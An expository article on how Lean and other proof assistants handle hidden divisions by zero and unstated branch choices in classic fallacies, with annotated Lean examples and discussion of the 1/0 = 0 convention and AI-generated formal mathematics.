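# Can machine-checked proofs catch hidden divisions by zero and branch errors in AI-generated mathematics?

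## Errors that notation hides, and the software that checks proofs

A mathematical fallacy is an argument that looks like a proof but leads to a false conclusion. Many of the best-known fallacies come from applying a correct rule to a case it does not cover, such as dividing by a quantity that is zero or treating a number as having one square root when it has two. Ordinary notation makes these errors easy to make because the symbols look the same whether or not the rule applies. Proof assistants are programs that check proofs step by step, and AI systems now produce a good deal of new mathematics in a form that these programs can check. Whether a proof assistant catches a missing condition depends on where the condition was left out.

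### A solution that disappears

Dividing both sides of the equation x² = x by x gives x = 1. Substituting 1 back in confirms that it is a solution, since 1² = 1. But 0 is also a solution, since 0² = 0, and the division removed it.

The division relies on the rule that if ab = ac and a is not zero, then b = c. The requirement that a is not zero is a side condition, a requirement under which a rule holds. In this example a is x, so the rule does not cover x = 0. Whoever wrote "x = 1" assumed that x was not zero without saying so. A side condition that a proof or statement needs but does not state is called a tacit assumption. Once someone sees the gap, it is easy to repair, either by treating x = 0 as a separate case or by avoiding the division. To avoid it, one can write x² − x = x(x − 1) = 0 and use the fact that a product of two numbers is zero only when one of them is.

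Cancelling x from x(x − 1) = 0 gives x = 1 and loses the solution x = 0, but nothing prompts anyone to look for the lost solution. The famous "proof" that 1 = 2 also divides by a hidden zero, but everybody knows its conclusion is false, so readers go back to find the bad step. Hart (2024), in a Gresham College lecture on false proofs, pointed out that any statement at all can be proved from one false claim. The answer x = 1, however, is correct, and substitution cannot expose the missing solution because it tests only the values that someone has already found. The contradiction appears only if somebody starts from the excluded value, x = 0, writes x(x − 1) = 0 and cancels x to get x = 1, and so 1 = 0. Maxwell (1959), in *Fallacies in Mathematics*, called this chain "rather outworn" and hoped that his book held little of the kind. Sometimes the same careless step does no harm, as when dividing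 x³ = x² by x gives x² = x, which still has both solutions.

Division is a partial function, which means it has no value for some inputs. Addition is a total function, which returns a value for every input of its type, a type being a kind of object such as "rational number". The notation hides this difference, because a/b looks like a + b and doesn't show that b must be nonzero. Proof assistants often make division total by assigning a value to division by zero; Lean, for instance, sets 1/0 equal to 0. Square roots and logarithms pose a different problem, because they can have several possible values and the notation shows only one.

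Whether the condition matters depends on what the letters stand for, which the notation also tends to omit. In the positive fractions, any number can be divided by any other, and x² = x has the single solution 1. *Dividing By Zero* (1998), a conference paper on why these arguments persuade people, describes how a pupil could learn that division always works while "number" still means a positive fraction, and then carry that law into a system that contains zero. The paper's writer once went through the proof that 2 = 1 line by line, knowing that something had to be wrong, and could not find the error. It showed up only when the number 5 replaced the letters and one line became 10 × 0 = 5 × 0. The writer later traced the oversight to a half-remembered argument that division is always possible. That argument dealt with positive numbers and then negative ones, which left a vague feeling of having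 covered zero twice.

### Collections of fallacies

Mathematicians have long collected such arguments. W. W. Rouse Ball left arithmetical fallacies out of the first two editions of his book of mathematical recreations because some seemed too obvious to print, and added them when readers disagreed. His list includes a division by zero, a logarithm of −1 and a product of square roots, which cover most of the types of fallacy that matter here.

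Maxwell distinguished three kinds of error. A mistake is a slip of no further interest, such as a misreading. A howler is an error that "leads innocently to a correct result", such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. A fallacy "leads by guile to a wrong but plausible conclusion". His first example is a false proof that every triangle is isosceles. For a triangle with angles A, B and C, the sine rule yields sin(C + ½A) = sin(B + ½A), and the argument concludes that C = B. But two angles also have the same sine when they add up to 180 degrees, and these two always do, because their sum is A + B + C. Maxwell thought finding the false step was the less interesting part. He also wanted to replace it with the correct deduction and fully explain the difference between the wrong theorem and the right one.

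The sorting works because the reader of such a book knows from the start that the conclusion is false. With a new theorem, the reader doesn't know in advance whether the conclusion is true, so a fallacy and a sound proof may both seem plausible, and a howler is hard to tell from either.

### What a proof assistant does

Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Agda, check mathematics mechanically instead of relying on a reader to suspect an error. People or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in the proof assistant's formal language, and the software checks them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle do this by hand, but there are too many steps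 for that to be practical, so a computer does it. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most.

Lean users start from a library of definitions and theorems, so they do not have to define the rational numbers themselves. The main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by Hales's count. The user writes a formal statement, which is the theorem in Lean's language without its proof, and then the proof. Most users write the proof as short instructions, called tactics, which Lean expands into a complete proof object. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of this object and accepts or rejects the proof.

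Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the system's soundness does not depend on its tactics. A faulty tactic may build a faulty proof object, but the kernel still has to check it. Users can also export the object and run a different checker on it, even on another machine. One such checker is Nanoda, which is written in Rust. They still have to trust the code of whichever checker they run.

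Here is a short theorem in Lean, about the equation above:

```lean
theorem root_is_one (x : ℚ) (hx : x ≠ 0)
    (h : x * x = x) : x = 1 :=
  mul_left_cancel₀ hx (h.trans (mul_one x).symm)
```

The keyword `theorem` introduces the statement, and `root_is_one` is a name the user chooses. In `(x : ℚ)`, the colon means "of type" and ℚ is the type of rational numbers, so x is any rational number. Two labeled hypotheses follow. `hx` is the hypothesis that x is not zero (`≠` means "is not equal to"), and `h` is the hypothesis that x times x equals x (`*` means multiplication). After the closing bracket, `: x = 1` gives the conclusion. `:=` ends the formal statement and begins the proof.

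The proof is the third line. `mul_left_cancel₀` is Mathlib's name for the cancellation rule, which yields b = c if a is not zero and ab = ac. (The small zero marks the version of the rule for number systems that contain a zero.) The first argument, `hx`, supplies the side condition that x is not zero. The second, in the outer brackets, is a proof that x * x = x * 1. There, `mul_one x` is the fact that x * 1 = x, `.symm` reverses it to x = x * 1, and `h.trans` joins the hypothesis x * x = x to that equation. Cancelling x then leaves x = 1.

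Here the condition that a schoolbook solution leaves implicit is stated as a hypothesis, and the proof uses it.

### What acceptance means

When the kernel accepts a file, we know only that the file's proof establishes its formal statement from the axioms and definitions it uses.

The kernel checks only the formal proof, not any other argument a journal article may give for the same theorem. If the kernel rejects a proof, that doesn't show the statement is false, since a true statement can have a bad proof.

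Axioms are assumptions accepted without proof. The axiom of choice, a standard principle of set theory, is optional in Lean, though Mathlib uses it freely, as most mathematicians do. Users can add other axioms. The `native_decide` tactic proves a claim by running compiled code, and Lean records its use as an extra axiom because anyone who relies on the result must also trust the compiler.

Definitions are easier to overlook. A slide in de Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* has a two-line example, which he uses for another purpose. The first line defines a number called `large` to be 38, and the second proves that 37 < `large`. The kernel correctly accepts the proof. Someone who saw only the second line might think it was about large numbers, but the name doesn't affect the check, and the theorem states only that 37 is less than 38. Mathlib's definitions are written with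 far more care, but there too the meaning of a formal statement depends on its definitions, whatever its words suggest.

### Three places for an error

A hidden condition can therefore cause an error in a proof step or in the formal statement, or a mismatch between the formal and written versions.

A kernel exists to stop errors in proof steps. If someone deletes `hx` from both places in the theorem above, the cancellation rule lacks a hypothesis it needs, and Lean rejects the proof. De Moura gives a case from research. A mathematician was formalising a proof when `linarith`, a tactic for inequalities, failed at a step that needed 0 < n − 3. He had only n > 2, which allows n = 3, where 0 < n − 3 is false. He added a footnote to the published paper. The gap was small and easy for a human reader to miss, and it is a fair example of what this kind of checking is good at catching.

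The kernel cannot detect an error in the formal statement. Suppose the task was to find all rational solutions of x² = x, and somebody submits `root_is_one` as the answer. The theorem is true and its proof is correct, so the kernel accepts it, even though the hypothesis `x ≠ 0` excludes the solution 0. A reader who knows what to look for can spot that hypothesis. The defect is harder to see when the error is in a definition, or when the hypotheses can never all hold at once.

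An article can fail to match its formal version even when the formal version is flawless. For example, a Lean file might prove by factoring that every rational solution of x² = x is either 0 or 1, while the article states the same theorem but argues for it by dividing by x. The article's argument is invalid when x = 0, and a reader who learns the method from it will lose solutions elsewhere. In other cases the article claims more than the formal theorem does. These mismatches overlap with the previous kind of error, since a defective formal statement usually fails to match its text as well. But a defective statement calls for a close reading of the statement and its definitions, while a mismatch calls for comparing the article with the formal version.

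### Why the question matters now

Mathematicians have always taken most results on trust. No researcher can check everything that new work depends on, so people rely on authors they know and journals they respect, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls a "trust bottleneck". AI systems make this harder because they produce mathematics faster than anyone can read it. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. The AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026 reached 13 million lines in 11 days, about five times the size of Mathlib. In October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted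 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The supply of results this easy to produce will keep growing, and for much of it the kernel may provide the only line-by-line check.

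## What a proof checker does with a hidden division by zero

### The proof that 1 = 2, line by line

The best-known false proof in algebra starts from two equal numbers. In Kun's (2011) version, a = b and neither is zero. Multiplying both sides by a gives a² = ab, and subtracting b² gives a² − b² = ab − b². Both sides factor, so (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b. Since a = b, that means 2b = b, and dividing by b gives 2 = 1.

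The argument divides twice. The error is in the first division, which cancels a − b even though a − b is zero. The final division by b is valid because b is not zero.

In Lean the same argument looks like this:

```lean
theorem two_eq_one (a b : ℚ) (hb : b ≠ 0) (h : a = b) :
    (2 : ℚ) = 1 := by
  have h1 : a * a = a * b := by rw [h]
  have h2 : a * a - b * b = a * b - b * b := by rw [h1]
  have h3 : (a + b) * (a - b) = b * (a - b) := by
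    linear_combination h2
  have hab : a - b ≠ 0 := sorry
  have h4 : a + b = b := mul_right_cancel₀ hab h3
  have h5 : 2 * b = 1 * b := by linear_combination h4 - h
  exact mul_right_cancel₀ hb h5
```

Each `have` introduces an intermediate result, with a name, a statement and a proof. `rw [h]` uses the equation h to replace a with b, and `linear_combination h2` derives an equation from h2 by ordinary algebra. `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, so a user can test the rest of an argument before filling the gap.

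With the placeholder in, every other line is correct. The lines h4 and `exact` both use `mul_right_cancel₀`, Mathlib's rule for cancelling a factor on the right. Like the left-hand version used earlier for x² = x, it requires a proof that the cancelled factor is not zero. In the last line that factor is b, and the hypothesis `hb` provides the proof. In h4 the factor is a − b, so the rule requires a proof that a − b ≠ 0.

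Nobody can supply that proof, because the hypothesis h states that a = b, and from this Lean can prove in one step that a − b = 0. If the user deletes the `hab` line, Lean reports that h4 refers to an unknown name. If the user keeps the placeholder `sorry`, Lean lists it among the axioms that the theorem depends on.

The user can make the warning go away by moving `a - b ≠ 0` up into the hypotheses, next to `hb` and `h`. Lean then correctly accepts the theorem, because no numbers satisfy both a = b and a − b ≠ 0. The error has moved from the proof to the statement, which is now vacuous. Its hypotheses can never all hold, so the theorem implies nothing about 1 and 2.

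Moving everything in h3's equation to one side gives a(a − b) = 0, and Mathlib's theorem `mul_eq_zero` then gives the correct conclusion that a = 0 or a − b = 0. The second alternative is equivalent to the hypothesis a = b. Maxwell wanted this kind of repair. For x² = x, Mathlib already provides it as the theorem `eq_zero_or_one_of_sq_eq_self`.

Automation doesn't remove the need to prove that a divisor is nonzero either. Lean's built-in solver `grind` has its own definition of a field, a number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. In *Init.Grind.Ring.Field*, the rule a⁻¹ * a = 1 also requires a proof that a ≠ 0.

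### Why Lean can set 1/0 to 0

The Lean proof above cancels a factor without using a division sign, and the cancellation rule requires that factor to be nonzero. Lean does allow explicit division by zero. It evaluates 1/0 to 0, and Mathlib includes a theorem, `div_zero`, that a / 0 = 0 for every a. Calculators instead show an error, as HLF Foundation's *Why Dividing by Zero Is a Terrible Idea* notes, and many programming languages stop the program.

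Inoue (2025), in *Lean does not panic when division by zero*, asked whether Lean had to avoid crashing on division by zero to stay sound. Kenny Lau answered that a crash would not affect proofs, because proving something about an expression doesn't usually involve running it. Soundness depends on which theorems about 1/0 a user can prove.

Setting 1/0 = 0 does not let us prove 1 = 0 by multiplying both sides by 0. That proof would have to simplify (1/0)·0 to 1 using the law (a/b)·b = a, which in Mathlib (`div_mul_cancel₀`) requires b ≠ 0. Although 1/0 has a value, 0 still has no inverse, because any number times 0 is 0, including 1/0.

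No cleverer argument can derive 2 = 1 from the convention 1/0 = 0 either. Lean's `/` equals ordinary division when the divisor is nonzero and equals 0 when the divisor is zero. This is a legitimate definition by cases, much like that of the absolute value. *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (Paulson, 2021) explains that such a definition is conservative, which means that it proves nothing new about statements that don't mention the operation. In any proof that uses `/`, one can replace each a/b with its definition by cases. If the conclusion contains no division, the result is a proof of the same conclusion without any. Since 2 = 1 contains no division, the convention could prove it only if arithmetic were already inconsistent without division.

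Paulson created Isabelle, which uses the same convention. He compares the convention to Donald Knuth's decision to set 0⁰ = 1 in *The Art of Computer Programming*. That decision simplified the book and could not conflict with the literature, which left 0⁰ undefined.

Mathlib also builds the convention into its definition of a field. The usual axioms require an inverse for every nonzero number but don't specify 0⁻¹, whereas Mathlib requires that 0⁻¹ = 0. This is a condition in the definition, not an extra assumption about logic. Anyone showing that the rational numbers form a field in Mathlib has to prove it, which is easy because their inverse function already returns 0 at 0. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, mentioned as an advantage of fixing the value that each ordinary field then corresponds to exactly one field in Lean. Otherwise the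 rationals with 0⁻¹ = 0 and the rationals with 0⁻¹ = 5 would count as two different fields.

### Which laws keep their conditions

Mathlib's *Division (semi)rings and (semi)fields* explains that a total function is convenient because users don't constantly have to check that x ≠ 0 when they write x⁻¹. Any value for 0⁻¹ is safe, but choosing 0 also makes some familiar laws true without a condition. The table gives the laws that matter most for the fallacy, with their names in Mathlib.

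| Law | Condition | With a zero divisor, the law would give |
|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c (`add_div`) | none | 0 = 0 + 0 |
| (a·a)/a = a (`mul_self_div_self`) | none | 0 = 0 |
| a/a = 1 (`div_self`) | a ≠ 0 | 0 = 1 |
| (a·b)/b = a (`mul_div_cancel_right₀`) | b ≠ 0 | 0 = a |
| (b + a)/b = 1 + a/b (`same_add_div`) | b ≠ 0 | 0 = 1 |
| if a/c = b/c, then a = b (`div_left_inj'`) | c ≠ 0 | a = b for any two numbers |

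The first law, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, is the standard example of why the convention a/0 = 0 is useful. Buzzard once campaigned unsuccessfully for a/0 = 37. The law would then fail at c = 0, because the left side would be 37 and the right side 74.

The fifth law needs a condition because of one step in its proof. By the first law, (b + a)/b = b/b + a/b for every b, but replacing b/b with 1 requires b to be nonzero. Mathlib's theorem `div_self_eq_one₀` states that a/a = 1 if and only if a ≠ 0, so Lean can prove that a/a = 1 is false at zero, and no user could prove the law without the condition.

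Some Mathlib lemmas have weaker conditions than a textbook would give. In Lean, the law (a·b)/b = a also holds when b = 0 if a = 0 too, and Mathlib has a version with that condition. A proof that uses it is valid in Lean but would puzzle a reader who expects every divisor to be nonzero.

### Retrying the fallacy with division

Suppose someone now rewrites the false proof to use an actual division. The starting point is h3, the equation (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Dividing both sides by a − b gives

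(a + b)(a − b)/(a − b) = b(a − b)/(a − b).

Lean accepts dividing both sides by a − b with no condition, because division is a function and equal inputs give equal outputs. Since a − b = 0 and Lean defines division by zero as 0, the resulting equation is true but amounts to 0 = 0. To get from there to a + b = b, the user has to simplify both sides with `mul_div_cancel_right₀`, which requires the missing proof that a − b ≠ 0.

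*1/0 = 0* (Wayne, 2018) examines several attempts to derive a contradiction that readers had sent him. One starts from the value of 1/0, multiplies by 0, rearranges (1/0)·0 into 1·(0/0), and replaces 0/0 with 1 to obtain 1 = 0. No choice of value for division by zero makes both the rearrangement and the replacement valid, and which one fails depends on the convention. If x/0 = 1 for every x, the rearrangement is wrong, since (1/0)·0 is 0 and 1·(0/0) is 1. If x/0 = 0, the rearrangement is valid, but replacing 0/0 with 1 is wrong.

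Another attempt to derive a contradiction, which Wayne called "a really clever one", uses limits. As x approaches 0, sin(x)/x approaches 1, but under the convention sin(0)/0 is 0. This would be a contradiction if a function's limit at a point always equalled its value there, but that holds only for functions that are continuous at the point, and the convention makes sin(x)/x discontinuous at 0.

His general advice is to name the theorem that permits each manipulation. Lean requires this, so a proof of 1 = 0 that looks valid on paper can't be completed in Lean.

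Buzzard made a related point in March 2020 to a newcomer, Stanescu (2020), who had found a theorem that seemed to be a typo and raised it in *hyperreal.lean in math lib*. The theorem gave infinite hyperreals a "standard part" of 0, although they have none. (The hyperreals extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones.) Buzzard explained that the library's definitions are liberal and that its theorems include the necessary hypotheses. He said that a user who accidentally divides by zero won't be able to prove anything about the result. That is a little too strong, because the theorem a/0 = 0 and the laws without conditions still apply, but none of these leads back to ordinary division. Later that year Buzzard wrote a longer explanation on his blog, *Division by zero in type theory: a FAQ*, and Mathlib's documentation links to it for confused beginners.

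### Other designs

Many proof assistants, including Lean and Isabelle, set 1/0 = 0. Dominic Mulligan listed Mizar and HOL Light as two more, in a comparison that Carneiro (2015) added to in *Adventures in Formalization 4*. Rocq does the same for integers. In *Division and Mod by 0*, Tiwari asked why Rocq's library contained such an odd lemma, and another user replied that Rocq cannot construct a partially defined function, so the library defines an "extended division". Any formula that a mathematician would consider legitimate keeps its usual meaning, because its divisors are nonzero. These systems catch a zero divisor only when someone tries to apply a law that requires a nonzero one, so they miss it in an expression that nobody simplifies.

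**Unspecified values.** At the time of Mulligan's comparison, Rocq's standard library for real numbers treated 1/0 as a real number but didn't specify which one. TLA+, a language for specifying software, also leaves the value of 1/0 unspecified. Wayne quotes its creator, Leslie Lamport, as saying that 1/0 might equal √2 or anything else.

Inside a proof, this design stops the fallacy at the same point as Lean's. It also makes 1/0 = 0 unprovable, so a proof cannot rely on a particular junk value. However, some convenient laws can no longer be proved. If k is the unknown inverse of 0, then a/0 means a·k. The law (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c still holds when c = 0, since (a + b)k = ak + bk. But (a/b)(c/d) = (ac)/(bd), which Paulson lists as unconditional in Isabelle, is no longer provable for all values. With a = c = 1 and b = d = 0, it becomes k² = k, which cannot be proved about an unknown number.

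Users can prove odd things about an unspecified number, because it is still a number. *Opaque junk values for partial functions* (Voss, 2023) proposed unspecified values for Lean, and Gabriel Ebner replied that (a/b)² + 1 > 0 would remain provable for every b, including 0. Paulson gives an example from Isabelle, where "the natural number less than 0" denotes some unknown natural number. Every other impossible description of a natural number denotes the same one, so it equals the smallest even prime greater than 2. Voss eventually agreed that Lean's subtraction on natural numbers, where 1 − 2 = 0, was probably the best that could be done in practice.

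Other systems restrict the division expression itself by requiring a proof that the divisor is nonzero. In Agda, division takes this proof as an extra argument. Agda tries to find the proof automatically, and the user must supply it only if that fails. PVS, an older verification system, uses types to restrict the divisor to nonzero numbers. When a user writes a/b, PVS generates the condition b ≠ 0 for the user to prove, even if the division occurs in the statement of a theorem.

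With this design, the retried fallacy fails one line earlier, because writing (a + b)(a − b)/(a − b) requires first proving that a − b ≠ 0. The check also covers theorem statements, unlike designs that give division by zero a junk or unspecified value. It doesn't help with the first version of the fallacy, which contains no division sign. Catching that version depends on the condition in the cancellation rule, as in Lean. The check also doesn't help if someone adds the false hypothesis a − b ≠ 0 to the theorem, because that hypothesis supplies the proof that the division needs.

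Lean users can choose this design by using Mathlib's second division symbol, `/ₚ`, whose divisor must come with a proof that it has an inverse. Jireh Loreaux, a Mathlib contributor, suggested that anyone tempted by it should try using it to write 1/((2/3) + (4/5)). His own attempt needed a special rule so that Lean would accept 3 and 5 as divisors, and a separate proof that 2/3 + 4/5 is not zero.

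The more serious problem arises when a user rewrites an expression that contains a proof. Suppose `div x y h` means x divided by y, where h is a proof that y ≠ 0. The user knows that y = z and wants to replace y with z. Lean's `rw` tactic first replaces y with a blank and then fills in z. But h is still a proof about y, not the blank, so Lean rejects the intermediate expression with the message "motive is not type correct". The user has to replace h with a proof that z ≠ 0 at the same time as replacing y. In the discussion that Voss started, Patrick Johnson predicted that such errors would come up all the time if more functions took proofs as arguments. Eric Wieser added that a library often needs two versions of each lemma, depending on which side of the equation introduces the proof.

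The value of x/y might also depend on which proof of y ≠ 0 the user supplies. N. G. de Bruijn encountered this problem in AUTOMATH, the early proof system where, according to Paulson, he pioneered this kind of division. The value shouldn't depend on the proof, so the system needs a rule that treats all proofs of y ≠ 0 as interchangeable. Lean has such a rule, but it doesn't prevent the rewriting error, because h and its replacement prove different statements.

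Not everyone in the Lean community finds these drawbacks decisive. Reid Barton argued that a user nearly always needs to know that the divisor is nonzero anyway, and that a proof stored in the expression is available to automation wherever the expression appears. He was "fairly convinced that the mathlib wisdom on this is just wrong", though he didn't expect it to change.

**Undefined terms.** The last approach is to use a free logic, in which an expression can fail to denote anything. Dana Scott published an early example in 1977, and the proof assistant IMPS used one in the 1990s. In such a logic, x = x typically holds only if x is defined. Dividing h3 by a − b is therefore invalid, because neither side of the new equation has a value. This approach is closest to how mathematicians talk, and it catches the error at the division without putting proofs inside expressions. Free logics are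 not widely used, though. Their drawback, in Paulson's view, is that they require constant attention to whether terms are defined, which is seldom an issue in practice.

The idea can be imitated in Lean by having division return either a number or "no value". Lau used this to state and prove that the square root of x/(x − 1) is defined exactly when x ≤ 0 or x > 1. Lean's ordinary functions can't express that directly, since every expression has a value. But then addition, comparison and everything else must also handle "no value", and Lau asked people not to do it in Mathlib. The imitation also produces odd results. Reservoir's *Some Junk Theorems in Lean*, a collection of theorems that surprise mathematicians, includes a proof that 2 − 3, with subtraction as a partial function on the natural numbers, equals infinity, because the library builds "no value" and infinity in the same way.

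### The objection that the convention misleads readers

In December 2025, Boldt wrote to the Lean community in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*. He had just finished the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* and felt the convention did violence to "cherished defenseless notions". He worried that somebody might divide by zero deep inside a complicated proof and have Lean accept it. He also worried that people might misread Lean's theorems or formalise known mathematics wrongly.

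Loreaux answered the first worry by saying that junk values won't result in invalid proofs. Bhavik Mehta, another Mathlib contributor, explained that the usual "proofs" of 1 = 0 fail at a step where a theorem about division does not apply, such as line h4 above. Loreaux's answer is convincing on this question, and Paulson's argument about conservative definitions explains why it doesn't depend on anyone having tried every trick.

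The second worry, that people may misinterpret a formal statement, is harder to dismiss, and nobody in the discussion really tried to. Boldt said that when he sees a/b = 0 he concludes that a = 0. That is a mistake in Lean, where a/0 = 0, so Mathlib's theorem `div_eq_zero_iff` concludes only that a = 0 or b = 0. James Hanson agreed that this was a problem in principle and pointed to the Riemann zeta function, which has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics but has one in Mathlib because of the division convention. Loreaux thought the convention was worth the risk of misinterpretation. Mehta granted that reasonable-looking statements may not mean what they should, and said that Lean would then be accepting a correct proof of a dubious statement.

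Boldt replied with an example from the end of the textbook, a rule for changing variables in an integral. Mathlib sets the integral of a non-integrable function to 0, and the rule doesn't require the function to be integrable. He feared that one side might be 0 because the integral doesn't exist while the other happened to be 0. Sébastien Gouëzel agreed that the rule alone doesn't exclude this. He said a sensibly written library should also have a theorem showing that one side is integrable exactly when the other is. Mathlib has that theorem right before this rule, but a reader who looks only at the rule will not see it.

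Buzzard made the same distinction in 2020, when he told Stanescu that users need to be careful in the statements of theorems but not in the proofs. He thought this took no more care than normal mathematics, since a mathematician would never apply a function where it has no meaning. That assumption is fair for a mathematician writing a statement in a familiar field, but less safe for a beginner or an AI system that produces statements in bulk.

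Hanson returned to the subject in January 2026, in the discussion Inoue had begun. Riccardo Brasca had defended the convention that 1/0 = 0 there by saying that in mathematics there is no such thing as being undefined. Hanson objected that mathematicians use the idea "literally all the time", for instance about limits that don't converge. Voss considered the real justification to be that theorem provers cannot yet handle partial functions comfortably, and that the convention is an acceptable trade-off until they can.

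In the meantime, a cautious user can follow Etienne Marion's suggestion to Boldt and write the expected hypotheses into the statement, even where Lean doesn't require them. If a theorem about a/b includes the hypothesis b ≠ 0, then a/b = 0 means what Boldt took it to mean.

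## What a proof checker does with an unstated choice of branch

### Functions with several candidate values

Unlike 1/0, which has no natural value, √9 has two candidates, since both 3 and −3 square to 9. It means 3 only because mathematicians agreed to take the nonnegative root. This choice causes no trouble among nonnegative numbers, where the rule √(xy) = √x·√y holds because the product of two nonnegative roots is nonnegative.

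A complex number z has the form x + iy, where i² = −1, x is the real part and y is the imaginary part (Im for short). If z lies at distance r from zero and at angle θ from the positive real axis, then z = re^(iθ), where e^(iθ) = cos θ + i sin θ. The angle is ambiguous, because adding 2π to θ gives the same z. A square root of z lies at distance √r and angle θ/2, so adding 2π to θ adds π to the root's angle and changes the root's sign.

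A logarithm of z is any number w with e^w = z. The number e^(a+ib) lies at distance e^a from 0 and at angle b, so if z lies at distance r > 0 and angle θ, one of its logarithms is ln r + iθ, where ln r is the ordinary real logarithm. Adding 2π to θ gives the same z but a different logarithm, so every nonzero number has infinitely many logarithms, spaced 2πi apart. The logarithms of 1, for example, are 0, ±2πi, ±4πi and so on. *Logarithms and Complex Exponentials* in A First Course in Complex Analysis explains that the exponential function cannot have an inverse on the whole complex plane because it sends many inputs to the same output.

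Mathematicians usually get a single value by taking the angle θ with −π < θ ≤ π, called the argument of z, or arg z. This gives the principal branch of the logarithm, log z = ln r + i·arg z, and the principal square root of z, e^(½ log z). Mathlib's *The complex log function* uses this convention. So does *df-log* (2008), a definition in the Metamath Proof Explorer, the library of another proof checker.

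The principal logarithm jumps across the negative real axis, which is its branch cut. Just above −1 in the complex plane it is close to πi, and just below −1 it is close to −πi. Choosing a different range of angles moves the cut but does not remove it. In *"According to Abramowitz and Stegun" or arccoth needn't be uncouth*, Corless, Jeffrey and colleagues mention that one of them learned at school to use angles between 0 and 2π. They compare the choice of range to that of astronomers, who started each new day at noon until 1925.

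### The proof that 1 = −1

A short fallacy applies the product rule for square roots to negative numbers:

1 = √1 = √((−1)·(−1)) = √(−1)·√(−1) = −1.

The false step splits the root of a product into a product of roots. For real x and y, that rule needs at least one of them to be nonnegative, and here both are −1. In Lean, with real numbers, the argument has two gaps:

```lean
theorem one_eq_neg_one : (1 : ℝ) = -1 := by
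  have h1 : (1 : ℝ) = √((-1) * (-1)) := by norm_num
  have h2 : √((-1 : ℝ) * (-1)) = √(-1) * √(-1) :=
    Real.sqrt_mul sorry (-1)
  have h3 : √(-1 : ℝ) * √(-1) = -1 :=
    Real.mul_self_sqrt sorry
  exact h1.trans (h2.trans h3)
```

The tactic `norm_num` does arithmetic with specific numbers. In h2, `Real.sqrt_mul` is the product rule, √(xy) = √x · √y. Mathlib's *Square root of a real number* lists it with the hypothesis 0 ≤ x, while the variant `Real.sqrt_mul'` requires 0 ≤ y instead. Each `sorry` stands for a proof that 0 ≤ −1, which nobody can supply because the inequality is false.

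The gap in h3 arises because Lean's real square root is a total function that returns 0 for negative inputs. √(−1) is therefore 0 rather than i, √(−1)·√(−1) is also 0, and the rule √x·√x = x requires 0 ≤ x. In a March thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), which preserves the Lean community's discussions, Dan Abramov asked what ensures that someone eventually has to check nonnegativity. As with division, the simplification laws require this check as a condition of their use.

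With complex numbers, −1 has a square root, and the last step of the fallacy becomes correct. Mathlib writes the root as a power, (−1)^(1/2) = i, and i·i = −1. Only the condition on the product rule then blocks the fallacy. Mathlib's *Power function on ℂ* contains `mul_cpow_ofReal_nonneg`, which gives (ab)^r = a^r·b^r for nonnegative real a and b. This condition is stricter than necessary for square roots, since √(xy) = √x·√y holds for nonzero complex x and y whenever arg x + arg y is greater than −π and at most π. For x = y = −1 the sum is 2π, which is outside that range.

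### Clausen's paradox

Thomas Clausen published a harder example in 1827. For any whole number n, e^(2πin) = 1, and therefore

e^(1+2πin) = e.

Now raise both sides to the power 1 + 2πin. The right side becomes e^(1+2πin), which is e again. On the left, multiplying the exponents gives e^((1+2πin)²), and (1 + 2πin)² = 1 + 4πin − 4π²n². So

e · e^(4πin) · e^(−4π²n²) = e.

Since e^(4πin) = 1, it follows that e^(−4π²n²) = 1. This is true for n = 0, but for n = 1 the left side is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸.

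The false step is the multiplication of exponents, (x^y)^z = x^(yz). A complex power x^y means e^(y log x), so (x^y)^z means e^(z·log(x^y)). Multiplying the exponents replaces log(x^y) with y log x. The principal logarithm always has an imaginary part greater than −π and at most π, so the two are equal only if the imaginary part of y log x is in that range. In Clausen's argument, x is e and y is 1 + 2πin, so the imaginary part is 2πn.

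Mathlib's rule for multiplying exponents is `Complex.cpow_mul`. This Lean version of the false step uses it:

```lean
theorem clausen_step (n : ℤ) (w : ℂ)
    (hw : w = 1 + 2 * Real.pi * Complex.I * n) :
    Complex.exp 1 ^ (w * w) = (Complex.exp 1 ^ w) ^ w := by
  apply Complex.cpow_mul
  · sorry  -- -π < (log (exp 1) * w).im
  · sorry  -- (log (exp 1) * w).im ≤ π
```

Here `Complex.exp 1` is the number e. The tactic `apply` matches the rule's conclusion with the goal and leaves the rule's hypotheses for the user to prove. The comments show these remaining goals, which amount to −π < 2πn and 2πn ≤ π. The only integer n that satisfies both is 0. A proof that works from the definition of a power instead will need log(e^w) = w, and `Complex.log_exp` gives this only when the imaginary part of w satisfies the same two bounds.

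The equation (x^y)^n = x^(yn) holds without any condition for every integer n, because an integer power is repeated multiplication, with an inverse if n is negative. When the integer power is taken first, the corresponding equation (x^n)^y = x^(ny) can fail. Mathlib gives the example x = −i, n = 2, y = ½. Squaring −i gives −1, whose principal square root is i, so the left side is i and the right side is −i. The example also shows why the lower bound has to be strict, since the angle of −i is −π/2 and doubling it gives −π.

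### The exact correction

When one of these rules fails, the unwinding number measures the error:

K(z) = ⌈(Im z − π)/(2π)⌉ and log(e^z) = z − 2πi·K(z).

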